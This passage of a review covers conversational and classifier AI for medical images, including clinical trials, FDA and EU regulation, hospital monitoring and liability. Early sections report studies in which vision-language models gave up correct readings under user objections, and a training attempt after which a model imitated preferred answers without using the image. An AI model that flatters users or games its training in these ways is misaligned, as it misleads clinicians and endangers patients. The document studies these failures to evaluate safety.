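Newer models may resist objections better, but the evidence on them comes mainly from text. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested whether a patient's objections could correct a model's wrong diagnosis, and found that they helped only when the patient already had the right answer. In those cases, objections moved Claude Sonnet 5 from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 6.7% of conversations, compared with 51.9% for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. A better model has fewer wrong diagnoses to correct, so Claude's low figure doesn't show that it resisted correction. But if objections to image readings also help only when the person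 objecting has the right answer, they would add little for a doctor who suspects a mistake without knowing the answer.

### Getting a more independent answer

A model that never changed its answer when challenged would be no better, because a doctor couldn't correct it. Doctors need a model that changes its answer when the image supports their objection and otherwise keeps it.

Changing the instructions helps some models resist pressure. Xu and colleagues wrote a prompt that tells the model to list what the image shows, leaving out anyone's opinion, and then answer from that list. GPT-4o scored 69.4% for resisting pressure with this prompt and 27.4% when told only to reason step by step. MedDR, a medical model, scored lower with this prompt (34.7%) than when asked to play an expert (57.8%). Yuan and colleagues also reduced sycophancy with prompts, most of all by including several worked examples,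 and lost no accuracy on neutral questions.

Training has had mixed results. Aranya and Desai cite earlier work in which synthetic training examples partly reduced sycophancy in language models. In *To See or To Please* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer the answers it gave with an image over those it gave with a blank one. Accuracy barely changed, but the model's rate of answering by shortcut when the image was blank rose from 45.8% to 99.7%, because it had learned to imitate the preferred answers without using the image. A second attempt, using examples of successful step-by-step reasoning, also failed.

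Another approach is to make the system go back to the image. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) describes a system that answers each question about a chest X-ray by running software that extracts the relevant evidence. Its developers tested it on 1,946 dialogues of about 11 turns each. The same software supplied the reference answers, so the test measures whether the system reports the evidence accurately, not whether the evidence is correct. The heart disease chatbot that Barbu and colleagues tested restricts the language model more. The model only chooses which analysis to run, and the software shows the result directly to the user. Because the model never receives the result, it can't embellish it or adjust it to suit the user.

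Some models may already recheck the image to a degree. When Qwen3-VL-8B started with a wrong answer and the scripted user agreed with it, the model still switched to the right answer in 47% of cases, and in 70% when the user attached the prescription. Ahmed and colleagues think the prescription prompted the model to look at the image again. The other three models switched to the right answer in 7% to 21% of cases.

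Doctors can also protect themselves by committing to a reading before they see the AI's, which gives them something to compare it with and lets them notice when they are about to change their minds. But this isn't enough on its own. Everyone in the loan experiment decided first, and those with the GPT-4 chatbot still kept only 11% of the correct answers that the AI disputed. Another group used a scripted chatbot that steered them back to the reasons for their first decision. They kept 26%, about the same as the group with the ordinary scripted chatbot.

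The dermatology physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues also answered before seeing the AI's answer, and they kept 31 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. Their knowledge of the subject may explain why they kept their answers more often than the loan participants did. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither shows how much the order matters.

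The order also matters for the model. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study by Ping and colleagues of text-based medical dialogue, in which fabricated sources made models more sycophantic if they came with the question and less so if they came after the model had answered. If this holds for images, a doctor should write down a reading where the system can't see it, then get the system's reading before mentioning any disagreement. Typing "I think this is a skin fold, do you agree?" at the start would commit the doctor to a first reading, but it would also tell the model which answer to agree with.

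## Safety evidence from clinics and trials

In almost all the experiments with clinicians described so far, a wrong answer could not hurt anyone. To find out whether a system is safe in use, researchers have to study real patients. The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What happens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A model answers a fixed set of questions | Whether it helps or misleads a clinician |
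| Simulated case | A model works through a case played by an actor or written from records | How it copes with real patients |
| Reader study | Clinicians judge images or case descriptions, for example with and without AI | What they would do when busy and responsible for the patient |
| Supervised use | Clinicians use the system on their own patients and can overrule it | Whether patients would have done as well without it |
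| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Chance decides which patients get the AI, and researchers follow their health | Whether the result holds for another system or country |

The order is only a rough guide. A large study of supervised use with a well-matched comparison group can provide stronger evidence than a small trial, and a study that randomly assigns actors still involves no patients.

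Label-only classifiers have the highest level of evidence in breast screening. Models that draft reports have been used under supervision. Systems that discuss medical images have mostly been tested on benchmarks and simulated cases, although testing of text-only chatbots has gone further.

### MASAI, a randomised trial of a classifier

The strongest evidence for any of these systems comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes how the trial randomly assigned women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group of 52,872 women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group of 53,043 women, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers, but it did not discuss its readings with them.

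The main test was the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grow quickly after a truly clear mammogram, and others are visible at screening but missed. If the software had led radiologists to overlook more cancers, the AI group should have had more interval cancers.

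| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | about 5.0 | about 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | about 80% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the specificity and the control group's sensitivity come from the medical reference service epocrates. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a 29% increase in cancers found and a 44% cut in the number of readings. The figures marked "about" follow from that increase and the HealthDay and epocrates figures. In the control group, a sensitivity of 73.8% with 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women means that screening found about 5 cancers per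 1,000, and 29% more is about 6.4.

The radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with just over half as many readings. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Both groups had about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women.

In the trial, AI-supported screening was non-inferior on interval cancers, meaning that their rate was not higher than the control group's by more than a margin set in advance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and credits AI with reducing later diagnoses by 12%. But the rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*, which draws on information from the software's maker,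 also reports 27% fewer aggressive cancers, a figure based on even fewer cases.

It is also unclear how much the extra cancers found at screening matter. Screening found roughly 77 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some might have appeared later at a more dangerous stage, while others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help tell these apart, and the best measure would be deaths from breast cancer.

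Despite these doubts, MASAI provides the kind of evidence that London's argument for black-box systems requires. The radiologists could not question the software, and the case for trusting it rests on the outcomes of the women in the trial. Gommers and colleagues list only a Swedish cancer charity, the country's regional cancer centres and the government as funders, so the software's maker did not pay for the trial. MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results when AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* covered it.

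In the trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It doesn't show that the software would be safe alone, or that another hospital would get the same results from another product. Some proposals would have radiologists read fewer mammograms. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only those that the software rated as high risk, they would have had about 70% less to read, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it had found. Nobody would look at most of the images under such a scheme, so an explanation could not help anyone catch the missed cancers.

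### Classifiers in daily use

Hospitals have also studied classifiers that look for pulmonary embolism on CT scans. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, May 2026) reports results from Northwell Health, a US hospital system, where Aidoc's software agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans over 18 months. But the software missed 15% of the confirmed cases, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy.

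Both figures can be true because most of the scans showed no clot. The published rates fit roughly this picture for every 1,000 scans:

| | Clot confirmed | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a clot | 91 | 6 | 97 |
| Software did not | 16 | 887 | 903 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The software and the radiologists agree on 978 of the 1,000 scans, but the software fails to flag 16 of the 107 patients with a clot. A hospital that looked only at the agreement rate would greatly underestimate the risk to patients with clots. The table also leaves out any clots that both the software and the radiologists missed, because the radiologists' readings are the reference standard.

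Agreement with AI can also rise for reasons other than its accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Over the whole period, they agreed with 84% of its positive results and 97% of its negative ones.

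The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, which would make their growing trust warranted. They may also have stopped checking so carefully, especially as the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled. To distinguish between these explanations, which can't be done from the rate of disagreement alone, someone would have to re-read the scans without seeing the software's result and check whether the positive results that radiologists accepted in the second year were as accurate as those they accepted in the first.

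### Reports drafted by a model

A drafting system is a vision-language model that writes a report for the radiologist to check, edit and sign. The radiologist cannot ask the system questions, so studies of drafting test the value of a written report, not of a dialogue.

In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied a system that drafts X-ray reports, in live use at a group of 12 US hospitals from November 2023 to April 2024. The model produced a draft within seconds of an X-ray, and a small group of radiologists could choose a template that contained the draft. The team compared 11,980 X-rays that these radiologists reported using a draft with 11,980 that they had reported before they first used one.

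Average reporting time per X-ray fell from 189.2 seconds to 159.8. It did not change over the same period for radiologists without the model, so a general speed-up at the hospitals is an unlikely explanation. But the radiologists could choose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more often for easier images. They typically changed, added or deleted words equal to about 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays.

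Other radiologists then rated 800 of the final reports without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy, though 800 reports may have been too few to detect one. If 4.8% of ordinary reports contained an important error and drafts reduced this to 3.3%, two groups of 400 would include about 19 and 13 such reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

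The rates in that example come from Aidoc, which reported them for chest X-rays in November 2026 from a much larger study of its own drafting system, First Read. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a review of more than 20,000 cases. Specialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing which ones other radiologists had written with First Read's help.

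| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: discrepancies likely to matter clinically | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancies likely to matter clinically | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |

Aidoc presents the first two rows as relative reductions of 45% and 31%. The absolute reductions were 20 important discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. If the drafts caused these reductions, patients would benefit substantially.

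Whether First Read's drafts improved the reports depends on how cases came to be read with or without the tool. Aidoc calls the study a "preliminary blinded peer-review study", which describes how reviewers rated the reports but not how the two groups of cases were formed. If more careful radiologists had used the tool, or if it had received simpler cases, the reports would have looked better even if the drafts had contributed nothing. Random assignment would correct for this, but blinding the reviewers doesn't. The study also measures agreement between radiologists, not patient outcomes. Aidoc ran it on its own product, which is still investigational.

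Other studies support the idea that drafts save time. Carey, in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, reports that a model raised reporting efficiency by nearly a quarter in a study of 52,230 CT scans by a team that included Huang. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a reader study in which five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays. Drafts from a Korean model saved them an average of 14 seconds per image and made them more sensitive to certain findings.

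Another study examined the drafts before any radiologist had corrected them. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* reports that four radiologists would have accepted 70.5% of a specialised model's reports, compared with 73.3% of other radiologists' reports and 29.6% of GPT-4V's. The reviewers rejected more than a quarter of the human reports, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean a dangerous error.

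In one example from that study, the model's draft correctly reported a broken left collarbone that the radiologist's report did not mention. The draft also reported a left pneumothorax that none of the three radiologists who set the reference standard had seen, and it referred to a CT scan that the model had never received. A radiologist impressed by the collarbone finding might be less likely to question the pneumothorax.

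### Conversations in simulated cases

The main evidence on systems that can both hold a conversation and take in images comes from simulated patients. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a version that can also take in skin photographs, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and clinical documents during the conversation. This version tracks the information it has gathered and what is still uncertain, and uses both to select what to request next.

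Google tested AMIE on actors playing patients, including in cases with images and documents, and reported that it performed as well as primary care doctors or, in some respects, better. In August 2026, Palepu (2026), a research lead at Google, announced a version for video consultations that can respond to what it sees and hears. This version did well in a randomised study, also with actors as patients. Microsoft's MAI-DxO was more accurate than generalist physicians in simulated cases and chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

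An actor's case has a known answer and a script that contains the relevant facts, whereas real patients forget things, ask about something else or have a condition that nobody ever identifies. These tests also don't show what happens when a radiologist questions a system about a scan, because AMIE converses with the patient.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE has also talked to real patients, but without images. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025, and *The Lancet* published the study that October a year later. The patients had booked urgent appointments but did not need emergency care. Each one went through three steps:

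1. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient described the problem to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE asked questions and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.
2. A physician watched the whole chat through screen sharing and could stop it. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.
3. The patient saw a different clinician, who had received the transcript and a summary.

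AMIE could not examine the patients, read their medical records or look at any images. Of the 100 patients who finished the chat, 98 then attended their appointments.

The supervising physicians had instructions to stop a chat if the patient might harm someone, became very distressed by the AI or asked to stop, or if they saw a risk of clinical harm. They never had to stop one, which is reassuring, but 100 chats are too few to rule out a low rate of serious problems. If 3% of chats required a stop, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The study also excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health.

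No chats were stopped, but some contained errors. Brodeur and colleagues' preprint records three times when a supervisor stepped in with a comment, once to correct AMIE after it described a past operation as a future one. Accounts of the *Lancet* version give higher numbers. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* adds that a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility, which made the patient anxious.

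To measure accuracy, three physicians reviewed each patient's records eight weeks later and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched it, exactly or very closely, in 55 of the 98 cases (56%). The diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and among its first seven in 90%.

These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the diagnosis often depended on the judgement of a clinician who had been sent AMIE's list. Clinicians who adopted a suggestion from it would have made AMIE look more accurate. In the other 46 cases, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, but the difference was not significant.

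Other physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, consult the records and read AMIE's transcript.

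Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and in 57% of those visits they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study didn't record whether those changes were improvements. Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication for Google under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Clinicians said in interviews that patients arrived better prepared, but the study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it.

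AMIE writes out its reasoning between turns, along with a probability for each diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose as the conversation went on, whether or not its diagnosis was right, and did not predict its accuracy. They concluded that showing this reasoning to physicians would probably not improve their diagnoses, but the clinicians in the study never saw the reasoning, so the study did not test this.

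The live supervision makes it hard to generalise from the study. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of General Practitioners, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe the approach would be without that level of oversight. The researchers wrote that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a larger, controlled trial in China that randomly assigned 2,138 patients, some of whom used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 minutes without it, and patients who used PreA found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Specialists also rated PreA's reports as more useful than the control group's, but the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex. These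 results don't show that patients got the right diagnosis more often.

### Which harms researchers have measured

Most of the harms that people worry about have occurred at least once, but few studies in real care count them separately.

| Harm | Recorded example | Measured in real care? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | Software at Northwell missed 15% of confirmed clots | Yes, for classifiers and one drafting system |
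| Invented finding | A draft reported a pneumothorax that no radiologist saw | For drafts, only as part of overall error rates |
| Wrong side or place | Models often misplaced findings in tests | Not separately |
| False reassurance | Cancer diagnosed after a clear mammogram | Yes, in MASAI |
| Needless alarm | AMIE's mention of cancer made a patient anxious | Yes, for classifiers; one case with AMIE |

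Missed findings are the best-documented safety problem. The drafting model that Huang and colleagues studied also ran in the background on 97,651 X-rays, and software searched its drafts for unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent treatment. Together they missed 27% of these cases and raised false alarms on about one X-ray in 1,000. No clinician saw the alerts, so the test did not measure whether they would have helped patients.

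Rates of invented findings are harder to find. The experiments with erased lesions and missing images show how often models invent findings under test conditions, but in a hospital a radiologist may delete an invented finding before anyone counts it. The error rates for First Read apply to reports that a radiologist had already checked. To measure how often a model invents findings, a hospital would have to save the original drafts and compare them with the images.

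Left-right errors should be counted separately because they can lead a doctor to treat the wrong lung, and these models are known to be weak at locating findings. On the scale Huang and colleagues used, naming the wrong side would be a critical error if it changed the patient's immediate treatment, but the results don't separate left-right errors from other errors.

False reassurance may be the hardest harm to detect, because a patient who gets a normal report usually goes home. In MASAI, researchers could measure it by counting the cancers that appeared between Swedish women's screening visits. No published study seems to have done this for AI-drafted reports, or for systems that let a doctor ask whether anything else is wrong. Fewer than two of these interval cancers appear per 1,000 women, so a comparable breast screening study would need tens of thousands of participants, followed for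 at least two years.

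## How hospitals and regulators oversee the two kinds of system

Oversight works at two levels, and a feature that helps at one can hinder the other. A clinician checks a single reading, for instance whether an X-ray really shows a pneumothorax. A hospital or regulator checks the system over thousands of readings to find out how many cases it misses, in which patients, and whether that is changing.

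A label-only classifier that checks for 14 findings gives 14 answers for every X-ray. A hospital can compare these answers with reliable diagnoses and count the errors, and it will normally get the same count if it repeats the test on the same images. It can summarize the results in 28 numbers, a sensitivity and a specificity for each finding, but a radiologist can't tell from them whether a particular flag is a false alarm.

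A conversational system gives a radiologist a specific statement to check, but it is harder to test than a classifier that outputs only a label. Two radiologists who word a question differently may get different answers about the same X-ray, so test results depend partly on who is asking. The system's answers also don't come from a fixed list, so someone has to decide whether "possible trace of air at the right apex" counts as a pneumothorax, and whether naming the wrong side is worse than leaving a finding out.

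| Feature | One clinician, one reading | Hospital or regulator, over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | Gives little to check | Makes errors easy to count |
| Written reasons | Give specific claims to compare with the image | Need a skilled reader to score each claim |
| Follow-up questions | Address the clinician's own doubts | Make results depend on the wording |
| Saved transcript | Adds little during the reading | Records what the clinician saw and asked |

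The main advantage of a conversational system at the second level is its transcript. If a hospital also saves the clinician's first reading and final report, an auditor can see which of the system's answers came before the clinician changed their mind, and whether the system changed its answer when the clinician objected. But the reasons the system gives may not reflect how it produced its answer, so the transcript only records what it told the clinician.

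### Why an explanation doesn't exempt image-reading software in the US

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosis as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the agency replaced its 2022 guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026. It issued the current text, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), three weeks later. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of the law's conditions:

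1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

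The fourth condition resembles the argument for conversational systems, but a system that reads X-rays fails the first condition, whatever explanation it gives. In an FDA example similar to Google's wrist X-ray, software takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary with a diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against this software. If the same software also analyses the image to generate the findings, it is a device under FDA oversight.

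The guidance also recommends explaining the "basis" in a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, what data they used, how well it performed in clinical studies, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. A model's stated reasons, such as a paragraph about the lung edge, are something different and contain almost none of this information. The guidance rules out the exemption for urgent decisions, because clinicians wouldn't have time for a review and automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

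The FDA guidance counts summary information about the output of legally marketed detection software as medical information, not as an image. A language model that only discussed the output of an authorised classifier might therefore be exempt from device rules if it met the other conditions, while the classifier stayed regulated. The language model would then have the lightest regulation even though it couldn't look at the image again when a doctor asked. This is an inference from the guidance, not an FDA ruling.

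### What the FDA expects radiologists to catch

Most radiology AI reaches the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025.

The radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA for a partial exemption for four types of radiology software, under which makers would plan their own monitoring after sale. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the company's argument that the US process is burdensome, suits fast-changing AI badly, and leads manufacturers to offer American hospitals only some of their products.

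The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. The petition had argued that radiologists readily detect changes that make such software less safe or effective, by looking at the images or through routine testing. According to Carey, the agency replied that the true diagnosis may not be known until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

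Systems that explain their readings need to be checked against patient outcomes, just as classifiers that output only a label do. A doctor can ask such a system ten questions about a suspicious spot on a mammogram and still not have the biopsy result. Conversation may help with errors that are visible in the image, but finding the rest requires outcomes from many patients.

The agency also reported that over several years it had put every 510(k) submission for one type of detection software on hold, in each case partly because the performance testing or results were deficient. The makers' own testing often fell short at first even though the software's outputs can be counted, and many of these makers had already brought a similar product to market.

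### Whether any generative product has clearance

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 20 November 2024 to discuss how to regulate generative AI devices over their whole life cycle. Keith Dreyer, chief data science officer at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, presented slides titled *Narrow vs Generative AI*. He counted about 900 AI devices for medical imaging and summed up monitoring in the era of narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task, as "none". Classifiers are easy to monitor if someone counts their errors, but Dreyer's assessment, which was his own and not the committee's, suggests that this wasn't happening.

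As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have cleared any product that drafts a report from a medical image or answers questions about one. In June, Palmer (2026) reported in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the agency had authorised none of the drafting tools. Radiology practices were already using some of them, but only in research studies that an ethics board had approved.

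Three companies have an FDA "breakthrough designation" for a generative AI tool in radiology. Cognita received one in March, and *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes it as reportedly the first of its kind. Aidoc followed in June and Harrison.ai in November. The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and a faster review, but not permission to sell the tool. Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), calls its tool investigational and notes that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation.

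Regulators clear new technology more easily when it produces a familiar kind of output. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a product built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The product detects and locates suspected abnormalities, so a regulator can test it much like an older classifier.

Company executives told Palmer that a drafted report could mention thousands of findings, too many to validate one at a time, and that each can come with a location, a severity and a comparison with an earlier image. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, said these models are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

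One response is to treat the text as a list of specific findings. Aidoc's designation covers its tool only when it detects and describes four life-threatening findings. Harrison.ai tested its drafts on 14 findings and reports that, on average, they contained 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working without AI had missed. Such counts are useful, but they don't measure how often a draft invents a finding or whether its statements about anything outside the list are true.

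### The EU's duties and when they start

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an assessment by an outside body. Most software that reads images for diagnosis falls into this group, whether it is conversational or outputs only a label.

Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires a high-risk system to be clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that state its accuracy and limits. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises the next article as a duty to design systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.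 Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not require dialogue or a chain-of-thought explanation, so a label-only classifier with thorough documentation could probably satisfy them. A conversational system could have trouble meeting the duty on automation bias if its fluent text made doctors less likely to notice its mistakes.

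Most of this does not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable:

- **Since 2 February 2025**, hospitals and makers have had a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI. The new wording asks them to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level.
- **By 2 August 2027**, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that makers need not meet the same requirement twice.
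- **From 2 August 2028**, the high-risk duties apply to medical devices, a year later than planned.

Products already on the market by the last date are generally exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. A classifier that stays the same could therefore remain exempt for years. The maker of a conversational system who replaces the underlying language model would find it harder to argue that the design had not changed significantly. Until the high-risk duties apply, the EU's separate law on medical devices covers both.

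The regulation also gives one code to machine learning that processes images and another to generative AI. Assessment bodies may assess only the types of system for which they have been approved, so expertise in testing classifiers will not automatically qualify a body to test one that generates text.

The 2028 date may not last. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would revise device law and change how the AI Act treats medical devices. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply to these devices by default, though the Commission could bring back individual requirements.

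Industry wants a single set of rules. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complained in May that industrial AI had won an exemption and medical devices had not. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing bodies, warned in September against taking devices out of the AI Act, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

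### How a hospital can monitor a system

Regulators review a product mainly before it goes on sale, while hospitals see it in use every day. The American College of Radiology (ACR) supports continuous monitoring of AI after hospitals start using it, and clear requirements for who is qualified to use it. Four kinds of check would provide much of the oversight needed, but most of them are harder to do on a conversational system than on a classifier that outputs only a label.

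Before buying a system, a hospital can repeat the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues on its own X-rays, which the system is unlikely to have trained on. It should test the version it would buy, and also swap in a blank image and another patient's image. For a conversational system, it should also ask each question in several wordings and have someone object to correct answers. If the answers change with the wording more often than with the image, the hospital has a good reason not to buy the system.

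**Drift checks.** Drift is a change in performance over time, for instance after a software update or the arrival of a new scanner. The simplest check is to count flags. Suppose a classifier normally flags 5% of 2,000 X-rays a week, which is 100 flags. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of

√(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 10

so about 95% of weeks should have between 80 and 120. A week with 60 needs investigating, though the cause may be healthier patients. The edema classifier whose flags nearly vanished at a new hospital would have failed this check within days. With free text, other software must first extract the findings from each report, and it can make mistakes or drift too.

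In a blinded second reading, a radiologist rereads some of the images without seeing the AI's output or the first report. The sample has to include images on which the system found nothing, and a small sample of those can mislead. In the Northwell figures, about 16 of every 903 unflagged scans showed a clot. A random 100 of those scans would contain fewer than two missed clots on average, and about one in six of these samples would contain none.

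Reviewers take a random sample of the system's unedited reports or conversations and check each statement against the image. They can count wrong sides, invented findings and false statements that something is normal. If the true rate of an error is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* reports is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So 300 reports without a wrong-side error rule out only rates above about 1%. At a 1% rate, a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would have 1,000 reports with a wrong-side error.

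Hospitals could make a conversational system easier to oversee by requiring it to fill in a fixed list of findings alongside its text. They could then monitor the list as they would a classifier's output and use software to check for contradictions between the list and the text. This check would miss any error that appeared in both.

Monitoring devices after sale finds problems only after patients have been exposed to them. The FDA gave the limits of this monitoring as one of its reasons for keeping premarket review, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

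### Who answers for a persuasive mistake

The doctor in the earlier skin-fold example might believe the system's false statement that no vessels are visible beyond the line, and put in a chest drain without checking. If the drain injured the patient, the doctor, hospital and manufacturer could all face a claim. No court seems to have ruled on quite this situation.

In a US malpractice case, the usual question is whether the doctor was as careful as a reasonably competent colleague would have been. The system's explanation could support either side. The doctor can argue that relying on it was reasonable because it was detailed and medically sound. The patient's lawyer can answer that it described a visible sign, and that the doctor could have seen from the vessels on the X-ray that the description was false. A label alone would have been less persuasive, but it would also have given the doctor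 no specific false statement to check.

Hildt notes that opaque systems worsen concerns about accountability and liability, because their users can't easily know when to rely on them. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't reflect how the system reached its answer doesn't solve this problem and makes it harder to notice. It would be unfair to treat a doctor as fully informed just because the system gave many reasons.

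A claim against the manufacturer would concern the product, for example whether it was defective or had inadequate warnings. Evidence that an explanation format leads doctors to accept wrong answers could be relevant, since the maker could perhaps have foreseen the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets injured people claim for a defect without proving negligence. A wrong answer would not by itself prove a defect, because every diagnostic system makes some errors.

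The hospital chooses the system, sets the workload and decides whether anyone monitors the results. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the EU's rules divide responsibility for automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, unevenly between makers and the organisations that use their products. It also argues that a duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. A radiologist with two minutes per X-ray might still accept the system's answer even if the maker displayed a warning about over-reliance on every screen.

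A saved conversation would probably be important evidence in any such case. It could show that the doctor asked about the vessels and received a false answer, or that the doctor never asked, but not whether the doctor looked at the X-ray before accepting the reply.
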